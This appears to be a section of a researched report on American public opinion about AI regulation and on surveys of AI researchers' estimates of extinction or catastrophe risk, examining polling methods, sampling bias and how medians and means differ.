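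ChatGPT's weekly users more than quadrupled between the late summer of 2024 and February 2026, but the overall level of concern in Pew's surveys hardly changed. Personal use alone therefore seems unlikely to raise or lower general concern. There is better evidence linking use to fears about jobs. Sanders (2026), of the Associated Press, reported that frequent use at work and alarm about being replaced had both increased, though this could be a coincidence. *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, by Makridis, examines the link further using four rounds of Gallup surveys from 2023 to early 2026, some of which followed the same workers over time.

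In most rounds, people who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as occasional users to think their jobs were very likely to disappear within five years. Still, only about 3% to 4% of all workers thought this. The link between frequent use and fear was 11.1 points weaker among workers who felt that their organisation cared about their wellbeing, and this held when Makridis compared the same workers at different times. The result therefore can't be explained by naturally anxious people using AI more, but it could reflect something else that changed at the same time, such as an employer introducing AI and starting to plan layoffs in the same month.

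Two patterns suggest that workers' job fears reflect what AI can do in their own occupations. Makridis found more fear in jobs where generative AI can do a larger share of the tasks, and the gap between these jobs and others began to widen in early 2026. NJBIA, a New Jersey business association, reports from Gallup's data that fear of obsolescence rose from 8% to 20% among college-educated workers between 2021 and 2023, but barely changed among other workers. A general worry about the economy would probably have affected both groups, whereas chatbots that write and analyse text mainly threaten office work.

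The job market may still explain part of the more recent increase. In *Concern about finding a job is spiking*, Brown and Rothschild (2026) report a sharp rise in concern that people who want work can't find it. They suggest that fear of AI may be damaging confidence, but people who can't find work might also blame AI for a shortage of jobs that has other causes.

Job fears don't necessarily explain concern about AI as a whole. Expectations of job losses and general concern rose together among young people, but not among Americans aged 50 to 64. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of that older group who expected AI to reduce jobs rose slightly in Pew's surveys, from 69% to 72%, while the share who were more concerned than excited fell from 56% to 47%.

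## What the public asks governments to do

Large majorities of Americans support rules for AI when pollsters ask about them. Far fewer name AI as one of the country's main problems, and pollsters have hardly tested what people would give up for the rules they support. The answers can differ this much because people give up nothing by approving of a rule over the phone. A tenant might support stricter lift inspections, never think about lifts when she votes, and object once the inspections raise her rent.

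### Support for rules

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, funded by the university, 91% of adults said it was important for the United States to establish "guardrails" for AI systems, including 74% who said it was very important. In the same poll, 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it.

Quinnipiac also asked which of four options for how fast US companies should develop AI came closest to respondents' own thinking. Respondents most often chose slowing down (47%), followed by stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated (30%). The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion.

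Of the 77% who wanted companies to slow down or stop, 47% wanted them to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop. Campaigners for a moratorium, meaning a halt to some kind of AI development for a period or until conditions are met, can fairly count only the 30% as supporters. Some of the 47% might accept a halt as their second choice, but we can't tell from this question how many. The 30% may also disagree about how long a halt should last, since one "until their safety can be evaluated" could take weeks or decades, depending on what counts as an evaluation.

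The AP-NORC Center interviewed a probability sample of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. The center is a joint project of the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was about right. *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Fortune, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

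Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in October 2026, 66% of respondents wanted more AI regulation, up six points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less. If both samples had about 1,000 people, the margin of error for the change would be around 4.4 points, so the rise is probably real. Navigator is a progressive polling project that also publishes advice on political messaging, and its summary of the poll doesn't name a funder.

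Navigator also asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts from outside government and the industry came first, with 48%, ahead of a new federal agency (33%) and AI companies (21%). Most people want more regulation, but no body on the list had majority support.

Support for slower development and more regulation crosses party lines. The table, which shows percentages, also includes a poll that the commercial firm YouGov conducted for The Economist from 29 May to 1 June. In that poll, only 1% thought AI was moving too slowly (YouGov, 2026).

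| Poll | Answer | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 65 | 71 | 59 | 66 |
| Labow (AP-NORC), September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 64 | 76 | – | 54 |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Wants more regulation of AI | 66 | 74 | 56 | 61 |

Republican support for slowing AI development was 12 points lower in the September poll than in the late spring poll, but different firms ran the polls using different methods, so the comparison is weak evidence of a change. If support did fall, some Republicans may have been following President Trump, who by early October had argued against slowing down on the grounds that China might gain an advantage. The margin of error for Republicans in the AP-NORC poll was probably around five points, so their 54% may not reflect a true majority.

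### How high AI ranks

How an issue ranks depends heavily on whether respondents choose from a list. In April 2026 the Pew Research Center, funded mainly by its parent body, the Pew Charitable Trusts, asked 5,103 adults how big a problem each of 13 issues was for the country. *Money in politics, health care affordability rank as top national problems* (2026) reports that money in politics ranked highest, with 74% calling it a very big problem, and unemployment lowest, at 36%. AI has no rank because Pew didn't include it, a choice that partly reflects what its researchers expected to matter. The survey therefore doesn't show how big a problem the public considers AI.

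Gallup asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and lets them answer in their own words. The results in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* have no separate category for AI. The closest is "Advancement of computers/technology", which 1% of Americans named in September 2026. In July, less than half a percent named it, or fewer than about six of the 1,200 people interviewed.

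Some answers about AI may have been counted in other categories. Fear that AI will take jobs could fall under "Unemployment/Jobs" (1% in September), and a few other answers about AI might fall under "Other non-economic" (5%). Even if everyone in both categories had meant AI, the total would be about 7%, compared with 30% who named the government or poor leadership.

Still, many people may consider an issue serious even if few name it in response to Gallup's question. In April, 1% of Gallup's respondents named climate change or the environment, 1% named technology, and 3% named healthcare. In a Pew survey that month, 39% said climate change was a very big problem and 73% said the same of the affordability of healthcare. Pew's list didn't include AI. If it had, the share calling AI a very big problem might have been anywhere from modest to very high.

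Navigator Research uses a measure between these two, asking people to choose the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, the largest increase for any issue over the year. That put AI about level with crime and taxes, but well behind inflation (61%), the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%). In Public First's 15-country poll, just over a third named AI among their top concerns, but the question was about the next five years. That may explain some of the higher figure, since people can expect AI to become a major problem and still want Congress to deal with grocery prices first.

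AI doesn't seem to have decided many votes in the midterm elections of November 2026. In July, Pew asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted to hear candidates talk about. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) lists every answer given by at least 4% of them, and AI is not on the list. By late October, the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) on election day, about four in ten voters considered the economy the most important issue and about three in ten the state of democracy, which left about three in ten for all other issues combined.

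When Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) surveyed senior congressional staff in the spring, only 6% named AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living. A legislator who got that advice had little reason to fear losing a seat for ignoring AI, however many constituents supported guardrails. Navigator's later figures suggest that the advice was becoming outdated by the autumn.

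### What people would give up

Quinnipiac's phrase "even if it slows down AI development" describes a drawback only for people who want AI to develop quickly. People who think AI is moving too fast, 64% of adults in the AP-NORC poll, would see the delay as a benefit.

The two polls together still suggest that most people who didn't say AI was moving too fast accepted slower development for the sake of independent standards. If 86% of adults support the standards and 64% think AI is moving too fast, at least 22% (86 − 64) must support the standards without thinking AI is moving too fast. They make up about six in ten of the 36% who didn't say it was, though sampling error in both polls makes this figure approximate.

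Losing ground to China would be a more serious drawback. In a December 2025 poll commissioned by Fox News, eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach to AI that would manage potential risks to the United States, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, *Fox News Poll*, 2025). The question mentioned China only as a reason to move fast and didn't state that a careful approach would put the United States behind, so voters could choose caution while assuming the country would keep its lead. A harder question is whether they would still choose caution if it meant that China built the most capable systems first.

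Slightly less than half of AP-NORC's respondents considered competition with China highly important for the government's approach to AI, compared with about eight in ten for human control, according to Fortune. Respondents rated each goal separately, so they did not have to choose between them. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to value competition with other countries, so a question that made people choose between the two goals might divide the parties more than the questions about pace do.

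None of these questions mentions a price in dollars or a delay to a medical treatment. A question about medical delay would be an especially useful test, because Americans have the highest hopes for AI in health and science. Half of Navigator Research's respondents chose health and science as one of the two things about AI that made them most hopeful.

A pollster could measure how mentioning such a downside changes support for safety standards. A random half of the sample would hear Quinnipiac's question about the standards, and the other half would hear the same question with the added words "even if some new cancer treatments arrive two years later". Because the split is random, the difference in support would show the effect of the added words. With 600 people in each half, the margin of error would be about 4 points for each result and 5.7 points for the difference (4 × √2). A fall from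 86% to 70% would therefore be clear evidence of an effect, but a fall to 82% might be chance. People would only be imagining the delay, though, and might object more to a real one.

Proposals for new data centres, the buildings that house the computers on which AI runs, give people a more concrete choice. OODA Loop's *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* cites a March Quinnipiac poll in which 65% opposed building them in their community. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports 72% opposition in a later poll. Opponents would give up construction work and local tax revenue, but they would also avoid having a large industrial site nearby, so their answers can't show whether they would give up anything to make AI safer.

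### Does majority support oblige governments to act?

The democratic argument for binding rules is that AI affects nearly everyone, most people want it regulated, and elected governments should do what most people want unless they have a good reason not to. Critics doubt that the polls accurately measure what people want, and that governments should act on the polls even if they do.

Some respondents agree with whatever an interviewer proposes, out of politeness or to save effort. This tendency, called agreement bias, could have raised support for safety standards in Quinnipiac's poll, because the question described a single proposal and asked whether respondents supported or opposed it. In *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), a survey from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% agreed that it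 would have valuable ones, so at least 21% agreed with both the unfavourable and the favourable statement.

Those two statements can both be true, however, so people may have meant both. On a pair that conflicts more directly, 45.4% agreed that AI would make life better for the average person and 34.9% agreed that it would make life worse. These shares add up to less than 100%, so it's possible that nobody agreed with both. Only about half of AP-NORC's respondents gave high importance to promoting innovation, so they were selective too. These results don't suggest that most people agree with everything, though they can't rule out a smaller bias toward agreeing.

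Questions that offer answers in both directions avoid most agreement bias. When people can choose between more and less regulation, or between too fast and too slow, about two-thirds choose the cautious answer, compared with 86% and 91% in Quinnipiac's one-sided questions. The questions cover different things, so the gap of 20 to 25 points doesn't measure agreement bias, but two-thirds is the safer figure to cite for public support for regulation.

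Vague wording is a more serious problem, particularly with "guardrails". The word doesn't specify what companies would have to do, who would check, or what would happen to a company that refused. People could call guardrails very important whether they want to halt frontier development, ban only fake nude photographs, or rely on companies' own promises. The 91% shows that hardly anyone wants AI to have no limits, a position few people in the debate hold. "Independent safety standards" is more precise, and "requiring" companies to meet them implies a legal duty. The 86% is therefore better evidence of public support for binding rules, although the question left out who would write the standards and how strict they would be.

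Critics also point out that many people know little about AI or how a government might regulate it. Nearly half of Quinnipiac's respondents in March said they didn't know enough to judge whether the people leading AI development represented their interests. If support for regulation came mainly from unfamiliarity, it should be much weaker among people who use AI often. In Navigator's poll, 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, four points below the figure for all respondents, as did 57% of those who said they loved the technology. These people may not understand AI policy, but they at least know the product they want governments to regulate.

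Voters can also set a goal without knowing how to reach it. Few people could say which bacteria a food inspector should test for, but their wish for safe food is a good reason to employ inspectors. By this reasoning, opinion polls should have some weight in deciding how much risk the country accepts and much less in deciding the technical content of a rule. The popularity of independent experts in Navigator's poll suggests that many people would divide the work the same way.

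Many people probably want the government to do more to regulate AI, even though they expect it to do the job badly. In a Fox News poll from early 2026, 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, according to *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026). Opponents of regulation can cite this lack of confidence as a reason to leave AI alone. But in a March Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, OODA Loop reports.

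Pollsters with different owners and methods get similar results, which is the best reply to doubts about any one question. The share who think AI is moving too fast was about 60% in Fox News's poll, 65% in YouGov's and 64% in AP-NORC's. Chance is very unlikely to produce such similar majorities in three separate samples, and it would be odd for Fox News and a progressive messaging project to slant their questions in the same direction. The polls could still share an error. If people who are relaxed about AI are less willing to answer surveys, every poll will overstate the worry. But that error would have to be very large for the public to be evenly split, because 64% said AI is moving too fast and 8% said too slow.

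Public support for a policy doesn't prove that governments should adopt it. Majorities sometimes support policies that fail or that treat a minority unfairly, and a poll can't show whether safety standards would prevent the harms people have in mind. Economists' objections about lost growth and competition also need an answer on their merits. But when about two-thirds of the public want more regulation and about one in eight want less, a legislator who opposes any increase owes voters an explanation. A legislator who rejects a moratorium has much less to explain, because most people didn't choose one.

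Low salience weakens this demand for an explanation in practice, since few voters will punish a legislator who never gives one. The demand is still reasonable, because people rely on governments to deal with many dangers they rarely think about. If officials waited for lift safety to top the polls, they would act only after an accident.

Elections also give Americans few opportunities to express their views on AI. In July, 51% said they agreed with neither party on AI policy, the highest share for any of the 12 issues that Daniller and colleagues report. The next highest was 33%, for the budget deficit. In the AP-NORC poll, Labow found that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. A voter who wants stricter rules may have no candidate who clearly offers them, so a midterm result is very weak evidence of whether the public wants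 AI regulated.

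## Researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe

AI researchers surveyed in October 2023 gave a median estimate of about 5% for the chance that AI will lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. The survey covered 2,778 people who had recently published AI research. Other groups have given medians from below 1% to around 50%, and much of the difference comes from who answered and which outcome they had in mind. Campaigners cite such figures as evidence that informed people consider the dangers of AI serious.

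### What a 5% chance of extinction means

A researcher who gives extinction from AI a 5% chance is stating a degree of belief, and considers it about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of twenty. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's 5% chances of rain by seeing whether rain fell on about one in twenty of those days. There is no similar record for extinction, which AI has never caused and could cause only once.

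Humanity's survival to 2100 would do little to settle researchers' disagreement about the risk of extinction. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of extinction by then at 5% and another puts it at 0.1%. The first considers survival 95% likely and the second 99.9% likely, so survival would favour the second estimate by a factor of only 1.05 (0.999 ÷ 0.95).

A researcher might estimate a 5% chance of catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of three steps. She might put a 50% chance on companies building AI this century that could overpower humanity, a 20% chance on such a system trying to, and a 50% chance on it succeeding if it tried (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05). A colleague who puts the chance of an attempt at 40% but agrees with her other estimates would get 10%. Neither has data that would settle the disagreement. Many survey respondents probably don't do this calculation and just give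 a round number that feels about right.

### The AI Impacts survey

The 5% figure comes from the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, that had run similar surveys in 2016 and 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the full account of the survey and appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in October 2025.

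The team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. Of the people it reached, 2,778 (15%) responded, counting everyone who answered at least one question. The team first offered $50 to half of a group of about 2,000 researchers. Those offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress".

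To keep the survey short, the team gave each person a random selection of the questions. Everyone who got that far received one of three versions of a question about extinction:

- The general version asked for the probability of "future AI advances" causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.
- The loss-of-control version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
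- The 100-year version was the general one with "within the next 100 years" added.

All respondents also received a separate question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming that such machines would exist at some point, respondents divided 100% among five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

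| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

Respondents gave a higher median and mean probability to extinction from losing control of AI than to extinction from AI in general, even though the first is only one form of the second and so can't be more probable. Chance may explain part of this, since the shares who gave at least 10% (51% and 47%) differ by slightly less than the margin of error for the comparison, about 4.7 points. Naming a cause may also make an outcome easier to imagine, and so seem more likely. Either way, the difference between a median of 5% and one of 10% doesn't deserve much weight.

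On the long-run question, 68% of respondents considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Of the 671 respondents asked a further question, 55% attributed public concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Many researchers seem to think that the public worries for the wrong reasons, but that there is still something to worry about.

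The spread of ChatGPT didn't make researchers more pessimistic on this measure. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median stayed at 5%, where it had been in 2016. The 2023 survey covered more conferences than the two included in 2022, but this probably doesn't explain the fall, because authors from the original two gave much the same answers as the rest. Over much the same period, public concern in the United States rose sharply.

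### How one set of answers gives different headlines

Suppose ten researchers give extinction these probabilities: 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 90%. The two middle answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The answers add up to 183, so the mean is 18.3%. A newspaper could accurately report that the typical researcher sees a 5% chance of extinction, that researchers put it at 18% on average, or that four in ten see at least a 10% chance.

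If the researcher who answered 90% had not responded, the mean would have fallen to 10.3% (93 ÷ 9) and the median would still have been 5%. The mean is much more sensitive to whether a few very worried people respond. But the median does not measure how worried the more pessimistic half are. It would still be 5% if the two highest answers had been 21% and 22%.

The real answers to the general question are distributed in much the same way, with a median of 5%, a mean of 16.2% and 47% of respondents giving at least 10%. Since the lower half of respondents put the chance of extinction at 5% at most, the upper half must have put it at 27% or more on average ((16.2 − 0.5 × 5) ÷ 0.5). Reporting only the median of 5% leaves out this wide disagreement among researchers.

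The median is better for describing typical opinion. A government that considers every respondent equally likely to be right and wants one probability for planning should use the mean, because that is the probability it would get on average by adopting the answer of a randomly chosen researcher. However, few people would treat all 1,321 answers as equally good, and the extreme ones are the most likely to be careless.

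### What has appeared since 2023

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but the results had not appeared by the spring of 2026. Grace (2025) promised them "soon" that October in *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the survey's methods. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) is a prediction market on the new median, and in March 2026 its creator extended the deadline to wait for the results. The survey series therefore can't show how researchers have reacted to three years of rapid progress.

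Researchers' opinions about the pace of AI development may have changed. In 2023, 35% of respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, while 27% preferred the current speed and 38% preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two questions differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, and a person can favour a slowdown for reasons other than the risk of extinction.

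The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the newest large set of probabilities, from a survey conducted from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts). It defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity, over 800 million people today, within five years. This threshold is much lower than extinction, but it excludes a loss of control in which few people die.

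The experts gave separate answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The table shows the median expert's probability that AI directly causes a catastrophe by each date.

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
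| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Neither row is an overall estimate, because the overall risk also depends on how likely slow and rapid progress are. An expert who gave slow progress a 70% chance and rapid progress 30%, and who agreed with both medians, would put the overall risk by 2100 at 4.4% (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10). Someone who thought rapid progress almost certain would put it close to 10%. So two people can agree about how dangerous advanced AI is and still give very different totals because they disagree about how soon anyone will build it.

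Both optimists and pessimists told the Forecasting Research Institute in written explanations that faster progress raises the risk by leaving governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow to the size in the question, with some expecting smaller accidents to lead to protective rules first. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

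A forecaster who expects governments to step in will give a lower probability of catastrophe than one who expects them to do nothing. A low estimate is therefore a poor argument against regulation, because it may already assume that governments will intervene.

MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, in which 272 experts judged 24 types of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. If current trends continued without further intervention, the experts considered 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. With reasonable, cost-effective precautions, the number fell to five.

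The MIT study defined a catastrophe as any event with more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or comparable harm, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. Its figures therefore aren't directly comparable with a 5% chance of extinction, though they look far more alarming. The researchers also warn against adding the probabilities together, because the types of risk overlap.

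### How the choice of respondents moves the figure

The table compares the 2023 survey's estimates of the chance of extinction, or something close to it, with those of other groups. Both sets of 2022 figures come from an exercise by Karger and colleagues that Grace and colleagues summarise.

| Respondents | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | – |
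| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | – |
| AI authors, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% | 50.5% |

The safety leaders' median is about 66 times that of the superforecasters. Part of the gap arises because the superforecasters considered only extinction. Some may also reflect the roughly three and a half years between the two surveys, in which AI improved a great deal. But the leaders were attending an invitation-only summit on threats to humanity's survival, and the organisers warn that the sample probably leans towards people who had already decided that these risks deserve attention. The 59 leaders' answers ranged from 5% to 95%, so even the lowest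 matched the AI authors' median.

The Harvard audience shows the same effect in people who mostly don't work on AI risk for a living but chose to spend an evening on it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers they gave before the event began, so the speakers hadn't yet influenced them. The organisers adapted the general question from the 2023 survey, offering ranges instead of a blank space and adding the word "unimpeded", which may have led people to imagine a world without safeguards. Even so, the audience's mean was three times that of AI researchers, probably largely because of who chose to attend.

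Safety specialists might give high numbers because they know more, or they might have become safety specialists because they were already worried. The same question arises in the 2023 survey, where AI authors who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction probability of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about them. The survey can't show whether thinking about the problem raised people's estimates or whether people who were already worried thought about it more.

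Superforecasters (people with good forecasting records) doubted in 2022 that AI would kill everyone, but they seem to expect it to cause a serious accident. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%.

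Estimates by famous individuals vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01%, for the AI scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and cautions that people define "doom" differently. Journalists tend to quote people who have recently made alarming statements. In September 2026 a departing safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Such people may have information that others lack, particularly about unreleased systems, but their warnings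 don't show what most researchers think.

### Who answered and who declined

Only 15% of the authors invited to the AI Impacts survey took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, suggests that such surveys attract junior people and those keen to be heard.

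The team used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Mitchell was right about seniority, because authors with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as authors in general. But this had little effect on the results. Among all respondents, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 59% of those with at least 1,000 citations. The figure was somewhat lower, at 48%, among people who had spent at least 20 years in their field. Authors in Asia were also less likely to respond. Respondents who had studied there gave a higher median for extinction (10%, against 5% for Europe and North America), so the lower response rate in Asia would have reduced the overall estimate.

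These comparisons can't detect differences of opinion between people with similar careers, so Grace relies on other evidence for that. The invitation didn't mention risk, 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, and only 10% said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest. Among respondents who had hardly thought about the subject, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was still 5%, and these people are unlikely to have taken part in order to warn others.

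Some researchers did decline the survey because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took the viewpoint of people who fear extinction. Grace accepts that this happens but thinks it is rare. If the people who didn't respond were only half as likely as respondents to give extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, the share among everyone invited would be roughly 33% (0.15 × 58 + 0.85 × 29). The median would then be below 5%, but a third of them would still see a substantial danger.

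Grace also compares the AI Impacts survey's 15% response rate favourably with 4% for O'Donovan and colleagues' survey of researchers. That comparison is slightly unfair, because O'Donovan and colleagues published a rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire, roughly as AI Impacts does. The AI Impacts rate is still about twice as high.

### An outcome without a mechanism

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey encouraged "baseless speculation" because it never specified how AI would cause extinction. Dietterich objected that some questions required respondents to assume that machines will outperform humans at everything, which not all researchers expect.

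Dietterich's point applies to the long-run question but not to the three versions of the extinction question, which don't make that assumption. Respondents' mean estimates were higher without it, so the assumption doesn't seem to have produced the alarming results.

Van Erven's objection is harder to answer. A question about the total risk can't name one mechanism without excluding the others. The loss-of-control version of the question did specify a broad cause, and the answers were similar. But respondents didn't have to explain their reasoning, so a reader can't tell whether an answer of 5% was considered or casual, and a regulator can't tell from the number what to regulate.

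The outcome being estimated is also vague. Grace concedes that respondents may have been thinking very little about literal extinction, since some wrote in other disasters and "severe disempowerment" covers a great deal. The safety leaders' comments show the same ambiguity. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not be a bad future. Another wouldn't count it as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped events after humans as we know them were gone. Headlines that report "a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity" therefore overstate what respondents said.

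### A sponsor with an interest in the answer

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the survey. Open Philanthropy promotes effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to human existence. Critics told Scientific American that these links may have shaped the survey's questions.

Grace replies that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so the team has little reason to please any particular funder. She adds that the team spent much of the grant, about $100,000, on paying respondents, which reduces bias. The team also registered its analysis plan in advance and published its questions and anonymised data, so critics can check for manipulation.

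This is a good defence against the charge of slanting the answers but a weaker one against the charge of choosing the subject, because a funder has no need to pressure a team that already considers extinction an important question. The choice of subject matters for public debate, since surveying thousands of people about extinction produces headlines about it. When O'Donovan and colleagues let researchers name their own chief worry, only 3% named extinction. The two results are compatible, because a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something more likely and more immediate.

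### Can researchers forecast at all?

Grace and colleagues agree with their critics that AI researchers have no proven skill at forecasting, and their own results provide plenty of evidence of this. In 2023, respondents as a group gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but for every occupation the date was 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together, yet they were about 70 years apart. The estimate for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey.

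Estimates of small probabilities may be especially unreliable. Karger and colleagues found that college graduates gave extinction estimates almost a million times lower when the question included examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. If AI researchers respond the same way, one who writes 5% could mean a much smaller chance. Grace doubts this, because someone who believes the chance is one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1%. She also points out that many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which nobody would write for a tiny chance. Her arguments are reasonable, but the simplest test would be to give the examples to a random half of the next survey's respondents.

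Superforecasters have better evidence of forecasting skill, but their records come from questions that were resolved within a few years. Nobody has a track record of predicting extinction, and there is no way to tell whether 0.38% or 5% is closer to the truth.

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which discusses the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, says that expert opinions are valuable for showing how people close to the technology perceive its risks, not for prediction. Grace makes a similar claim for the 5% figure. People used to say that nobody who worked in AI worried about extinction, which would have been a strong reason for the public to relax, and the survey that produced the figure showed that this was false. She also argues that governments can't avoid guessing, because a legislator who leaves frontier AI alone on the grounds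 that the danger is unproven is also relying on an estimate of its probability, usually an unstated one.

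## What researchers worry about most, and how that compares with the public

AI researchers worry most about what people will do with AI. When a team at University College London (UCL) asked them in 2024 for their single greatest worry, about 10% described malicious use and only about 3% described extinction. Researchers share many of the public's fears but expect far more good to come from AI.

### How the UCL team found its researchers

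O'Donovan and colleagues found researchers through arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before peer review. They collected 43,325 papers by 165,226 authors, posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language processing. They invited a random selection of these authors, sent two reminders and offered no payment. Company researchers also post on arXiv, so the list probably covers industry better than a list of journal authors. It still misses people who never publish, who may include many engineers at the companies that build frontier models.

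From invitation to analysis, the number of people fell at each stage.

| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 99,516 | 100% |
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Finished it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Answered the question about their greatest worry | 3,718 | 3.7% |

The team analysed only finished surveys, and excluded about a fifth of those because the respondent hadn't ticked a consent box. More than 95% of invited researchers are missing from the results, so the figures could easily be off by several percentage points. But the finding that few researchers put extinction first would hold even if those who gave no answer were twice as likely to do so as those who answered, because the share among everyone invited would still be below 7%.

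Seventy-seven percent of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, 71% had doctorates and 81% were men. They worked in 92 countries, led by the United States (25%), the United Kingdom (11%) and China (8%). The survey was available only in English, which may have lowered the share from China.

### What the researchers wrote

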